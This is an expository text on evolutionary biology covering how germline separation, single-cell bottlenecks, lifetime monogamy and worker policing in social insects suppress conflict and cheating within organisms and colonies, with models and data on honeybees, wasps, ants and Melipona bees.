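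Both sets of lines passed through single-celled spores in every round, but this gave the fusing lines no protection, because nuclei from many spores soon shared a single colony. To keep relatedness high, a body must begin from one cell and then stay closed to others. Even preventing fusion did not fully protect the fungus from cheats. Two cheats that produced about 64 and 7 times fewer spores than the ancestor when grown alone did as well as an ancestor they could not fuse with, perhaps because they used enzymes or cell contents that leaked from it.

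Fusion has similar effects in a colonial sea squirt, *Botryllus*. Howe and colleagues report that after two colonies fuse, some strains stop helping to build the body and survive only as stem cells in the blood and as eggs or sperm. They call this the only known example in animals.

### Setting the germline apart

A bottleneck sorts cheats from cooperators only when the body reproduces. Many animals also restrict which cells can give rise to eggs or sperm. Those cells are the germline, and the rest of the body is the soma. Once the two have separated, a mutation in a skin or gut cell dies with the body, however fast the cell multiplies. Only mutations that arise before the separation or in the germline can reach the next generation.

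The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* sets its germline apart after four cell divisions. Mice do so about six and a half days after fertilisation, and humans after several weeks. This separation is hard to reverse in such animals. When experimenters take a 16-cell sea urchin embryo and remove the cells that would give rise to the germline, the animal develops normally, but its gonads contain no eggs or sperm.

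Leo Buss proposed in the 1980s that the germline came to separate early from other cells because cells were competing to enter it. Howe and colleagues doubt that this explains how the division of labour began, because the first animals probably had too few cells for many mutations to arise. Efficiency is a more likely cause. In the group of algae that includes *Volvox*, a cell cannot swim and reproduce at the same time for long, and in *Volvox* different cells do the two tasks. Once bodies were larger, selection against cheating may have moved the separation to an earlier stage of development.

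Another idea, which Bourke credits to Reeve and Jeanne, explains why body cells would leave reproduction to another lineage. As a body grows, its cell lineages accumulate different mutations. A lineage that mutates less than the others stays closer to the original genotype, so each of the others is more closely related to it than to the rest. If only one lineage can reproduce, the others do best if it is the one that has mutated least. Reeve and Jeanne call this lineage a "virtual dominant" because it keeps its monopoly on reproduction without force.

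Many organisms lack one or both safeguards. Plants form their reproductive cells late and in many places. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) gives the example of an old oak, where the pollen-making cells on two branches may last have shared an ancestor hundreds of years ago. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, often reproduces by budding off a miniature animal made of many cells, and its stem cells produce both body tissue and germ cells throughout life. Some strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* reproduce only by splitting in two. These strains have lived in laboratories for decades and seem to function as well as sexual strains, although flatworms from asexual populations carry more varied mitochondrial DNA.

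Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, tested whether early separation of the germline and a one-cell bottleneck in every generation are associated with greater complexity in 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Lineages that separate the germline early had more cell types than others with the same number of cells, though this result came mainly from animals. Lineages with the bottleneck had neither more cells nor more cell types than those without it.

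This is evidence against the idea that a complex body needs a bottleneck in every generation, but not against the importance of clonality. All these lineages belong to groups whose bodies form by cell division, and an occasional bottleneck may be enough to remove cheats. The researchers also counted a bottleneck as strict if they found no report of budding or splitting, so they may have misclassified little-studied species. The germline result may arise because early separation reduces conflict, or because it allows more specialisation in body cells, which no longer have to be able to make eggs and sperm.

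### Does fitness move from cells to the body?

Richard Michod describes the origin of multicellular life as a transfer of fitness from cells to the body. *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* (Michod 2022) reviews models in which a group of cells grows from a few founders, often just one. One gene determines whether a cell cooperates or defects. A second gene, the modifier, changes how the group develops, for instance by setting aside a germline or by making cells police one another. The modifier can spread because it reduces selection within the group and makes offspring groups resemble their parents more closely.

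Before the modifier evolves, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its cells. Afterwards, according to Michod, group fitness no longer equals this average and has become "decoupled" from cell fitness. For example, a swimming cell in *Volvox* leaves no offspring colonies of its own, yet colonies with such cells do well.

Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, reply that the two kinds of fitness cannot differ if one measures them over the same period and in the same environment. If bodies keep an average of 1,000 cells while their number doubles in a month, the number of cells must double too. Bodies can multiply faster than cells only while the average body is shrinking, so the two growth rates are equal once the mix of body sizes stops changing.

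Group fitness and cell fitness seem to differ because they are measured over different periods. In an experiment with *Pseudomonas* bacteria, researchers measured the success of groups over a complete life cycle but the growth of cells over only part of one. The groups improved while the cells grew more slowly, so group fitness appeared to have decoupled from cell fitness. Bourrat and colleagues, some of whom had run the experiment, now interpret the result as a fall in short-term cell growth that increased the long-term growth of both cells and groups.

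Michod's more recent work with Deborah Shelton instead uses counterfactual fitness, the fitness a cell would have if it left the group. This falls towards zero as cells become dependent on the body, even though their fitness inside the body may be high. Bourrat and colleagues accept that counterfactual fitness captures this dependence but object to the word "transfer", because a fitness that no cell actually has cannot be transferred. They also note that biologists have no agreed way to measure it. One could shake a culture so that groups never form, or use mutants that cannot form them, and the two methods may give different answers.

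Bourrat and colleagues propose tracking traits instead of fitness. Early in a transition, cells often face a trade-off, such as between dividing quickly and holding the group together. A mutation may later break the trade-off, letting cells combine traits in a way their free-living ancestors could not. Bourrat and colleagues treat such events as markers of a transition. Their proposal leaves Michod's account of modifiers largely intact, since a germline reduces selection among cells whether or not fitness moves from the cells to the group.

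In *Individuals*, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) asks whether an organism's parts still meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection. He describes the cells of an animal as "partly de-Darwinized". They still vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, but descent from a single cell keeps the variation small, and because the germline is separate, a body cell's success in dividing has little effect beyond the life of the body.

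Godfrey-Smith scores wholes on three features: how narrow the bottleneck is, how far reproduction is restricted to certain parts, and how well the parts work together. Mammals score high on all three. An oak has a narrow bottleneck but little separation between reproductive cells and other cells. Aspens often spread by sending up new trunks from their roots, which is a wider bottleneck than a seed. A slime mould has no bottleneck, although some of its cells give up reproduction to form the stalk. Because each feature varies by degree, a part can lose much, but not all, of its capacity to evolve independently.

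### Cancer as renewed selection among cells

Cells descended from one founder are genetically identical only until the first mutation. Godfrey-Smith cites a calculation by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers for the human body, which has about 10¹³ cells and 10¹² cell divisions a day. Each division has about a 10⁻⁹ chance of changing any given letter of the DNA, so every position in the genome changes about 1,000 times a day somewhere in the body. Since a letter can change into any of three others, each possible single-letter change occurs hundreds of times a day.

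Most of these mutations do nothing or harm the cell, and selection among cells removes many of the harmful ones. A few make the cell multiply when it should not. Relatedness at the mutated site is zero, so clonality no longer restrains such a cell, and all the conditions for natural selection among cells are present again.

Cells can compete without this breakdown. In developing fruit flies, healthier cells regularly divide and replace weaker ones. The losers have the same genes as the winners, so selection favours the same outcome for both, even though the losers die. Cancer differs because a mutation has made the cancerous and healthy lineages genetically different at the relevant site.

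*The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* divides the body's defences into those that reduce the number of mutations and those that reduce the advantage a mutant gains. Most of Howe and colleagues' examples belong to the second group. Tumour-suppressor genes limit the damage that selection among cells can do, tissues confine stem cells to particular places, and the immune system attacks cells that behave abnormally. Selection on whole bodies has shaped these defences over many generations, but each uses resources that the body also needs for growth, reproduction and fighting infection. Tumours tend to arise where the defences are weakest.

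A tumour's evolution ends with its host, except in the transmissible cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, traces each of these cancers to a body cell that evaded its host's controls. The cell's descendants still accumulate mutations and undergo selection in their own right, long after the first host has died.

These tumours are in effect parasites descended from their host's own species. Their cell lines can reach bodies other than the one in which they arose, much as mixing allowed cheats to spread in the slime mould and the fungus. Rainey adds that such a lineage need not remain harmful. In laboratory populations of bacteria, mutant cells that first exploited a group have come to serve as its germline.

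### One mated pair, one colony

An insect colony founded by sexual reproduction can't be a clone, but lifetime monogamy can give it a different kind of bottleneck. One female founds the colony with the sperm of one male, and neither is ever replaced. Ant, bee and wasp queens mate only at the start of adult life, and ancestrally each mated with a single male. A termite queen stays with one male for life.

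If the queen has mated with one male, a worker's average relatedness is 0.5 to both her siblings and her offspring. For selection to favor helping, she needs to add only slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. If the queen has mated with *k* males who father equal shares of the brood, average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.25 + 0.25/*k*. With two males it is 0.375, and a worker has to add more than 1.33 siblings for each offspring she gives up. With ten it is 0.275, and she has to add more than 1.8.

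Monogamy needs to be lifelong so that selection favours helping for long enough to change the workers' bodies. If a mother took a new mate each season, her older daughters would be raising half-siblings, and selection would preserve their ability to leave. West and colleagues add that lifetime monogamy gives all the workers the same interest in helping, since each has a relatedness of 0.5 to the young it raises.

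In 2008 Hughes and colleagues used the family tree of ants, bees and wasps to reconstruct the mating habits of ancestral species. They concluded that all eight independent origins of eusociality, in which workers raise the young of others, occurred in lineages where females mated once.

Olejarz and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, question whether this shows that monogamy was a cause of eusociality. If females in nearly all ancestral species mated once, those in the ancestors of eusocial species would have too, whether or not monogamy helped eusociality evolve. The same method would also show that all eight ancestors had the group's unusual system of sex determination, because every species in the group has it.

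The strength of the evidence depends on how common single mating was. If females mated once in half the ancestral species, the chance of finding single mating in all eight cases by luck would be 0.4%. If they did so in nine species out of ten, it would be 43%. Jacobus Boomsma, the main proponent of the monogamy hypothesis, says in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* (2025) that no study has found multiple mating to be more than a fringe phenomenon in several groups of bees and wasps related to the eusocial ones. He uses this to criticise models in which helping evolves under multiple mating. It also supports the objection of Olejarz and colleagues, because the rarer multiple mating was, the weaker the evidence from the eight cases is.

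The case for monogamy relies partly on theory, and modellers have disagreed. In simulations, Nonacs (2011, *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*) found that helping often spreads faster when females mate several times, because a more varied brood, though less closely related, is more likely to contain at least one helper. Olejarz and colleagues modelled a later step, in which workers that already live in a colony stop laying eggs, and found that single mating had no consistent effect.

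Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, traced the latter result to Olejarz and colleagues' assumption that a gene variant for sterility makes every worker showing its effect completely sterile. When such a variant is rare and recessive, half the workers in an affected colony are sterile if the queen mated once, and a quarter if she mated twice. If a colony works best with a quarter of its workers sterile, double mating has an advantage that has nothing to do with relatedness.

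Davies and Gardner allowed variants that sterilise only some of their carriers, so that a quarter of the workers could also be sterile in a colony with a singly mated queen. They then generated 500,000 cases with different effects of sterility on colony output, leaving out those in which a worker's sterility harms other workers. In about 36,000 cases, sterility could spread under single mating but not under double mating. The reverse never occurred. In the rest, sterility could spread under both or neither.

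Lifetime monogamy probably makes eusociality much easier to evolve. In the model from *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, eusociality can arise even when females mate two or three times, if colonies grow fast enough. With the growth rate measured in a real paper wasp, however, it could spread only under single mating. A wider comparison by West and colleagues also supports the importance of monogamy. The transitions that met their strict standard and joined members of one species all took place in clones or in families with lifetime monogamy, and none began with unrelated individuals coming together.

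### Was there any conflict to resolve at the origin?

In Boomsma's view, as Bourke summarises it, a major transition occurs when a bodily change permanently commits helpers to helping. This requires a group that no new genes can enter after the founding pair. A cell in a clone is related by 1 to both its sister cells and its own descendants, and a helper in a monogamous family is related by 0.5 to both its siblings and its own offspring. Because helpers are as closely related to the young they can raise as to the young they give up, there is no conflict to resolve, and helping needs only a small but consistent advantage over many generations. In this view, policing and other ways of controlling conflict came later and refined organisms and colonies that already existed.

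Bourke agrees that descent from a single cell removes conflict within bodies, provided that earlier conflicts among genes, and between the cell and its mitochondria, were already under control. The first multicellular organisms were small clones with few mutations. The relatedness between any two of their cells was 1, so a cell's genes were passed on equally well whichever cells became the germline.

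It does make a difference in a family. Bourke points out that a future worker faces three decisions, and that Boomsma's equality fully describes only one of them. The values below are for species in which both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, such as termites.

| Decision | Relatedness if she takes the worker's role | Relatedness if she does not | Who loses if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an adult, help or leave | Siblings, 0.5 | Own offspring, 0.5 | No one, if she is equally productive either way |
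| As a larva, become a worker or a queen | A sister's offspring, 0.25 | Own offspring, 0.5 | The mother and adult workers, if too many larvae become queens |
| As an adult, leave the queen in place or replace her | Siblings, 0.5 | Own offspring, 0.5 | The queen, whose offspring (0.5) give way to grandoffspring (0.25), and other workers, whose siblings (0.5) give way to nieces and nephews (0.25) |

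In ants, bees and wasps, relatedness to a sister's offspring is 0.375 instead of 0.25, but the conflicts are the same.

A larva's choice between becoming a queen and becoming a worker creates a conflict with the adults because a colony has room for only so many new queens. A larva that becomes a worker leaves the place to a sister, so she gives up offspring of her own and gains nieces and nephews. The adults are equally related to all the larvae and don't benefit from any particular one becoming a queen, but they lose if the colony is short of workers. This conflict produces the surplus queens of *Melipona* bees. Bourke concedes that the conflict may often have remained only potential, because the adults could decide the larva's fate.

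Replacing the queen is the more serious problem for Boomsma's account. A worker can raise siblings as closely related to her as her own offspring only while her mother is alive and fertile. In a small early colony, the queen might die or stop laying, and each worker would have few rivals for her place. Selection would favour workers that kept the ability to mate, which would delay the commitment that Boomsma regards as the transition. A body avoids this problem because its germline is a lineage of cells and does not depend on one cell surviving.

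Boomsma answers that the ancestors already lived in closed groups, in which no worker could mate with an outsider and take over. Bourke replies that closure may itself have evolved during the transition. Females of many solitary bees and wasps mate with outside males while still at the nest, and workers often replace queens in social species without permanent castes. Workers of bumblebees and some wasps still have the organ for storing sperm, which is easier to explain if sterility evolved step by step. On this view, colonies grew larger, a worker's chance of becoming queen shrank, and workers then lost the ability to mate, which closed the colony to outside genes.

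Boomsma (2025) still calls the assumption that permanent castes arose from flexible roles unfounded. Bourke's argument that families and clones differ holds whichever account of the ancestors is right, because the larva's conflict follows from lifetime monogamy itself. Whether conflict over replacing the queen delayed the transition is a historical question, and settling it would require evidence of whether workers in the ancestral colonies could mate with outsiders.

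The two also disagree about how much damage later conflicts can do. Boomsma argues that conflict inside a closed group affects how it divides its resources, for instance between sons and daughters, but not how well it gathers them. Bourke's counterexamples include cancer, which can wreck the whole body, and colonies where too many larvae become queens and leave too few workers to find food. Workers that are likely to lay their own eggs later may also work less while the queen is alive.

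Once workers could no longer mate and found colonies, lifetime monogamy became less important. Howe and colleagues note that colonies with several queens, or with queens that mate many times, arose only after the transition. Their workers cannot leave to start new colonies, so a fall in relatedness no longer breaks the group apart. A more varied workforce may also resist disease better or divide tasks more efficiently. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters, and policing keeps nearly all worker-laid eggs from surviving.

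## How insect workers police one another

A worker ant, bee or wasp can have sons without mating because unfertilised eggs develop into males. These eggs have only the mother's set of chromosomes, while fertilised eggs have a set from each parent and develop into females. Workers of most species cannot mate, so they can lay only male eggs.

Bumblebee workers are an exception, because some can mate. *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* describes an experiment in which 41 of 89 young workers mated when they met males after five days alone, compared with none of the 90 that had spent five days with egg-laying workers.

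Workers' sons compete with the queen's offspring for food and care, and workers that lay eggs usually do less work. Other workers or the queen can respond by eating the eggs or attacking the worker that laid them. Biologists call this worker policing when workers do it and queen policing when the queen does.

### Relatedness to the colony's males

Here, a worker's relatedness (*r*) to a male is the share of her genes that he carries on average. Her own son carries half of them, so *r* is 0.5. Half of her genes came from the queen, and each of the queen's sons carries half of those, so *r* to a brother is 0.25.

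A worker's relatedness (*r*) to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen has mated with. Full sisters share all the genes they inherit from their father, because he has only one set, and on average half of those they inherit from the queen, so *r* between them is 0.75. Half-sisters share only half of those from the queen, so *r* is 0.25. If the queen has *k* mates who father equal shares of the workers, the average *r* between workers is 0.25 + 0.5/*k*. A worker passes half her genes to a son, so another worker's average relatedness to him is half as large, 0.125 + 0.25/*k*.

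| Male | Queen mated once | Mated twice | Mated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's own son | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Queen's son | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another worker's son | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker is always more closely related to her own sons than to the colony's other males. If the queen has mated once, the worker is also more closely related to her nephews than to her brothers, so she has no kinship reason to stop other workers from laying. Once *k* exceeds 2, she is more closely related to her brothers than to her nephews, and she gains by eating other workers' eggs. The queen gains from policing at any value of *k*, because her relatedness (*r*) is 0.5 to her sons and 0.25 to her grandsons.

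The threshold of two mates holds only if each surviving worker's son displaces one of the queen's sons. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank 2003) gives a more general condition. If each worker's son displaces *d* of the queen's sons, kinship favours policing when 0.25*d* > 0.125 + 0.25/*k*, where *k* is the queen's number of mates. When *d* is 0.8, kinship favours policing only if the queen has more than 3.3 mates, and when *d* is 0.5 or less, it does not favour policing however many mates she has. This policing moves reproduction from workers to the queen, and Frank stresses that it need not make the colony more productive.

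### The honeybee experiments

In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether honeybee workers treat male eggs laid by other workers differently from those laid by queens. They chose the honeybee because its queens mate with 10–20 males, and because only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. After 24 hours in the test colonies, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained (0.7%), compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%). A worker-laid egg was therefore about 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen-laid one, and in later three-day trials the figure was 2.3%.

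Some workers still lay eggs. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used genetic markers to identify eggs laid by workers in colonies with a queen. He estimated that workers laid about 7% of the male eggs, and that only about one worker in 10,000 was laying. Very few of the workers' eggs became adults. He called this a stalemate, in which cooperation depends on continuing antagonism between workers that lay eggs and workers that remove them.

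In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers give two reasons to reject other researchers' suggestion that the bees were simply clearing out eggs that would never hatch. Honeybees leave dead queen-laid eggs in place. Colonies that have lost their queen also usually rear a large batch of workers' sons, so workers' eggs are generally viable.

### Kinship and colony efficiency

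Honeybees fit the kinship account, but they are only one case, chosen because it was likely to fit. If kinship explains policing in general, workers' sons should be common where the queen has mated once and rare where she has mated many times. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) looked for this pattern in 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. It used genetic data on whether queens or workers had produced the males, and allowed for the evolutionary relationships between species.

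Workers did not produce a larger share of the males in species where they were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. The trend ran slightly in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant, although the sample gave a better than 75% chance of detecting a large effect. In 30 of the 43 species with this pattern of relatedness, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. In the European hornet, for example, queens usually mate once, but workers destroy one another's eggs.

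Hammond and Keller concluded that policing must often be beneficial because it makes the colony more efficient. Workers that compete to lay eggs spend less time foraging and feeding larvae, and they may produce more male larvae than the colony can rear. If they can't tell which of the queen's eggs are female, they may also replace future workers with their own sons.

The efficiency gain from policing does not have to be large. When the queen has mated once, a worker who replaces a nephew with a brother loses 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125 in relatedness. One extra young queen, related to her by 0.75, makes up for six such replacements. The population-genetic model in *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) likewise shows that even small effects of policing on efficiency can change predictions based on relatedness alone.

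There is good evidence that laying workers reduce a colony's productivity. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) collects figures for three wasp species in which queenless colonies with laying workers produced only 50%, 74% and 75% as much as colonies of the same size with a queen. In one of these species, the prairie yellowjacket, observers never saw laying workers forage; when active, these workers were laying eggs or harassing other workers.

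A later, larger comparison suggested that relatedness does matter. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that across 90 species, workers' sons make up on average 0.14% of adult males where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where workers are more closely related to other workers' sons. The difference remains after allowing for shared ancestry among the species. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that much of the variation is still unexplained, and that policing must have other benefits in colonies whose queen mated only once. Workers there may kill male eggs to make room for sisters.

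Relatedness therefore matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the queen still produces 86% of the males on average even where relatedness doesn't favor policing.

Policing can also change while relatedness stays the same. Colonies of the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* have one queen, which mates once. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* compared workers from 15 colonies at different stages of growth. A median of 90% of introduced worker-laid eggs survived for 24 hours in colonies with 60–80 workers, but none survived that long in colonies with more than 1,000.

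Workers in small colonies may not police one another because the colony needs every worker so badly that none would gain by laying eggs. Another possibility is that they lack the information to tell the queen's eggs from a worker's. A well-established queen's eggs carry a distinctive blend of waxy compounds, but a young queen's eggs are chemically almost the same as a worker's. Ants from small colonies can detect fine chemical differences, since they attacked workers from other colonies in 29 of 30 trials. They may tolerate all eggs because otherwise they would risk eating the queen's.

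### When policing removes the reason to try

Where workers eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay, selection favours workers that do not lay, even though a worker whose egg is eaten can lay another. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) named this result acquiescence in *When Resistance Is Useless*. Acquiescence can evolve without any individual worker learning anything or experiencing punishment.

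To see how strict policing must be, imagine a colony of *n* workers in which none lays. The queen lays *q* times as many male eggs as a laying worker would, and a worker-laid egg is *S* times as likely to survive as a queen-laid one. A worker who begins to lay replaces a fraction *S*/*q* of the queen's sons with her own, and gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in relatedness on that fraction. If she stops working, the colony produces 1/*n* fewer males and queens, which costs her (0.25 + *r*)/*n*, where *r* is her relatedness to her sisters. Laying pays when

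0.25*S*/*q* > (0.25 + *r*)/*n*.

Wenseleers and colleagues use *n* = 35,000, *q* = 25 and *r* = 0.3 for the honeybee. Without policing, *S* is 1 and the gain is 0.01, more than 600 times the loss. The gain equals the loss only when *S* falls to 0.16%, so workers would have to destroy more than 99.8% of worker-laid eggs to make all laying unprofitable. In a hornet colony of 400, one worker's labour matters more, so destroying 97.7% of the eggs is enough.

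Policing in honeybees has been measured at about 98.4% effective, slightly below the threshold for that species, which fits with a few workers continuing to lay. In hornets the figure is 98.0%, just above their threshold of 97.7%, but 2.8% of workers still have active ovaries. The hornet figure comes partly from a trial with only 79 worker-laid eggs, one of which survived, so the true value could easily be on either side of the threshold.

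If policing produces acquiescence, species with stricter policing should have fewer workers that try to lay. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe their own test of this prediction in nine wasps and the honeybee. They measured attempts by dissecting workers and counting those with active ovaries. Five of the ten species show the pattern:

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Worker-laid eggs destroyed, relative to queen-laid | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
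|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across all ten species, better policing was very strongly correlated with fewer laying workers (R = −0.94, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Higher relatedness went with more laying workers (R = 0.82), although Hamilton's rule alone would predict fewer, probably because closely related workers police less. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, more closely related workers laid less (R = −0.79).

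The sample is only ten species, nine of them from one family of wasps. But the results held after correction for shared ancestry, and the reversal in queenless colonies is hard to explain unless both relatedness and policing matter. Relatedness somewhat reduces egg-laying by workers, and effective policing can make nearly all of them refrain.

Acquiescence might also explain why workers in a few lineages have lost their ovaries or, like those of the leaf-cutter ant *Atta*, can't lay viable eggs. Wenseleers and colleagues point out that no one knows whether the ancestors of these insects policed one another, so the loss may have had a different cause.

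### A model of policing and self-restraint

A simplified version of a model by Frank shows how relatedness and policing combine in any group. Each member has a level of selfishness, *y*, and the group average is *z*. A member's fitness is

*w* = [*a* + (1 − *a*)*y*/*z*](1 − *z*).

The factor 1 − *z* is the group's output, which falls as average selfishness rises. The part in square brackets is the member's share of that output. Policing removes a fraction *a* of the competition, so members divide this fraction of the output equally. They compete for the rest, and each gets a share in proportion to its selfishness.

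Suppose all members have the same selfishness, and a gene variant then makes its carriers slightly more selfish. For each unit by which *y* rises in a carrier, the average in its group rises by *r*, because its groupmates tend to carry the variant too. Here *r* is relatedness to the whole group, including oneself. The rise in *y* increases the carrier's fitness by (1 − *a*)(1 − *z*)/*z*. The rise in the group average reduces it by *r*[(1 − *a*)(1 − *z*)/*z* + 1], because rivals compete harder and the group produces less. Selection stops changing selfishness when the two are equal, which happens at

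*z* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)/[*r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)].

| Share of competition removed (*a*) | *z* at *r* = 0.25 | *z* at *r* = 0.5 | *z* at *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

At *r* = 0.25, removing nine tenths of the competition cuts selfishness from 0.75 to about 0.23 and roughly triples the group's output, from 0.25 to 0.77. Removing half has a much smaller effect. Groups with low relatedness can therefore become very cooperative only if policing is strict. If *r* were zero, *z* would stay at 1 for any value of *a* below 1, because a selfish member would bear none of the loss it caused.

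In the simplified model, selfish attempts harm the group even when they fail, but in Frank's own 1995 model the group's output is 1 − (1 − *a*)*z*, so only the selfishness that escapes policing does harm. If an individual also loses nothing by trying, the harm that gets through, (1 − *a*)*z*, has exactly the values in the table, but the attempts themselves increase. At *r* = 0.25, they roughly triple as *a* goes from 0 to 0.9. Policing produces acquiescence only if trying itself harms the individual or its relatives. Egg-laying meets this condition because workers that lay do less work.

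In the 1995 model policing can also evolve, at a price. An individual that invests *a* in policing has its fitness multiplied by 1 − *ca*, where *c* is the cost of policing. Without any policing, selfishness settles at 1 − *r* and average fitness is *r*. A small investment *a* then costs the individual *car*. It raises the group's output by *a*(1 − *r*), and a share *r* of this benefit goes to individuals that carry the same variant. Policing spreads when *ar*(1 − *r*) > *car*, which simplifies to

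*r* < 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 0.4, for example, policing can spread only where relatedness is below 0.6. Low relatedness favours policing because unrestrained groups of distant relatives do so badly that policing is an improvement even when *c* is high. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so they gain less from policing. The kinship account of egg-eating also predicts more policing at low relatedness, but it bases this on which males the workers are most closely related to, not on how productive the colony is.

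### Colonies that lose their queen

Honeybee workers stop policing when their colony loses its queen and cannot replace her. They then rear a last batch of males before the colony dies out. About a month after researchers removed the queens from seven colonies, 36% of workers had active ovaries.

In the simplified model, with *a* = 0 and *r* = 0.3, 70% of workers would lay eggs. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues used a more flexible version, in which the first few laying workers can reduce the colony's output more than later ones. That version matches the observed 36% if the initial loss in real colonies is about four times as steep as in the simple model.

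Workers of two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, also exploit colonies that have stopped policing. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that these workers enter unrelated queenless colonies and lay eggs that the hosts raise.

### *Melipona* bees and surplus queens

A female larva usually does better as a queen than as a worker, so adult workers also police which larvae become queens. Honeybees rear most larvae in small cells and give them too little food to become queens. Only about one female in 10,000 becomes a queen, whereas theory predicts that 56% would if larvae could choose.

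*Melipona* bees rear queens and workers in identical sealed cells with similar amounts of food, so adults can't underfeed a larva to stop it from becoming a queen. More larvae become queens than the colony needs, and workers kill the surplus queens after they emerge. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2004) compares this surplus to the overuse of a shared resource.

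An early model predicted that 14–20% of female larvae should become queens, depending on whether the queen or the workers produce the males. The average across 21 *Melipona* species is 9.65%. A revised model in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* predicts 9.97%, using measurements from eight of these species. Much of the improvement comes from accounting for the harm done by surplus queens, which reduce the production of new swarms about twice as much as the earlier model assumed. Because this harm falls partly on a larva's relatives, greater harm leads selection to favor fewer larvae becoming queens, even without policing.

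The surplus queens may not all be wasted. According to *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees revisited*, some of them in one *Melipona* species leave their own colony and take over unrelated ones. If this were common in other species, the adults might themselves benefit from producing extra queens.

Killing surplus queens late does not deter *Melipona* larvae from becoming queens, because the colony occasionally needs a queen and each one starts with the same chance of being kept. In a related stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, normal queens grow in large cells, but a larva in a worker's cell can become a miniature queen. These dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens reared but head only 22% of colonies, because workers kill most of them. Wenseleers and colleagues calculate that a dwarf queen's chance of success is 4.6% of a normal queen's. Only 0.6% of larvae in worker cells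 develop into dwarf queens. Killing queens works as a deterrent in this species because workers kill mainly the queens that evaded control.

### Cape honeybees and forged eggs

Workers of the Cape honeybee of southern Africa can evade egg policing. They enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and lay eggs that the host workers do not remove, and several eggs can accumulate in a single cell. Ratnieks and Wenseleers suggest that the eggs may chemically mimic a queen's.

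Unlike most worker bees, a parasitic Cape worker can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs. She also has little to lose if the host colony declines, because she is not related to its members as its own workers are. Acquiescence depends on a high chance that a worker's eggs will fail and on harm to her relatives if she stops working, and both restraints are missing here.

### Who polices the police?

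Any honeybee worker can police the others by eating their eggs. Hardly any workers lay, so nearly all potential police have no eggs of their own to protect. In some other species, including the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, workers that destroy eggs also lay them. Biologists call this selfish or corrupt policing. It can still reduce the total number of workers' sons, because these workers destroy one another's eggs.

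Control by one individual is easier to overthrow than control by many. In bumblebee colonies, the queen does much of the policing, by eating workers' eggs, and workers sometimes kill her. In a colony where thousands of workers police one another, removing any one of them would not end the policing.

A different problem arises when policing lowers the fitness of those who do it. An individual that never cheats but leaves policing to others benefits without this loss, which theorists call second-order defection. In Frank's model of ostracism, cooperators give up some fitness to expel selfish members and then live in a more cooperative group. Competition between groups limits the number of free-riders, because groups with too few enforcers do worse.

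Some individuals can still police when others free-ride. Frank (1996) found that small differences in strength or resources can produce large differences in how much individuals police. The same effort is relatively less of a burden for a strong individual, so the strongest or best-fed members do most of the policing.

Successful policing can also remove the benefit that maintains it, because workers gain nothing by searching for worker-laid eggs once workers stop laying. The carpenter ant *C. floridanus* may have reached this point. Even after losing their queen, workers from established colonies took about 60 days to lay their first eggs, and 32% to 58% of worker groups laid none within 160 days. Workers are therefore very unlikely to lay in the presence of a fertile queen, yet they still destroy worker-laid eggs that researchers give them.

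*Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that policing may be a by-product of how the ants recognise their own colony's brood. They may follow a general rule of destroying eggs that don't match the ones they know, much as they attack ants from other colonies. Policing could then persist even if no worker ever tried to lay eggs.

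## Meiosis as a fair lottery and the genes that cheat it

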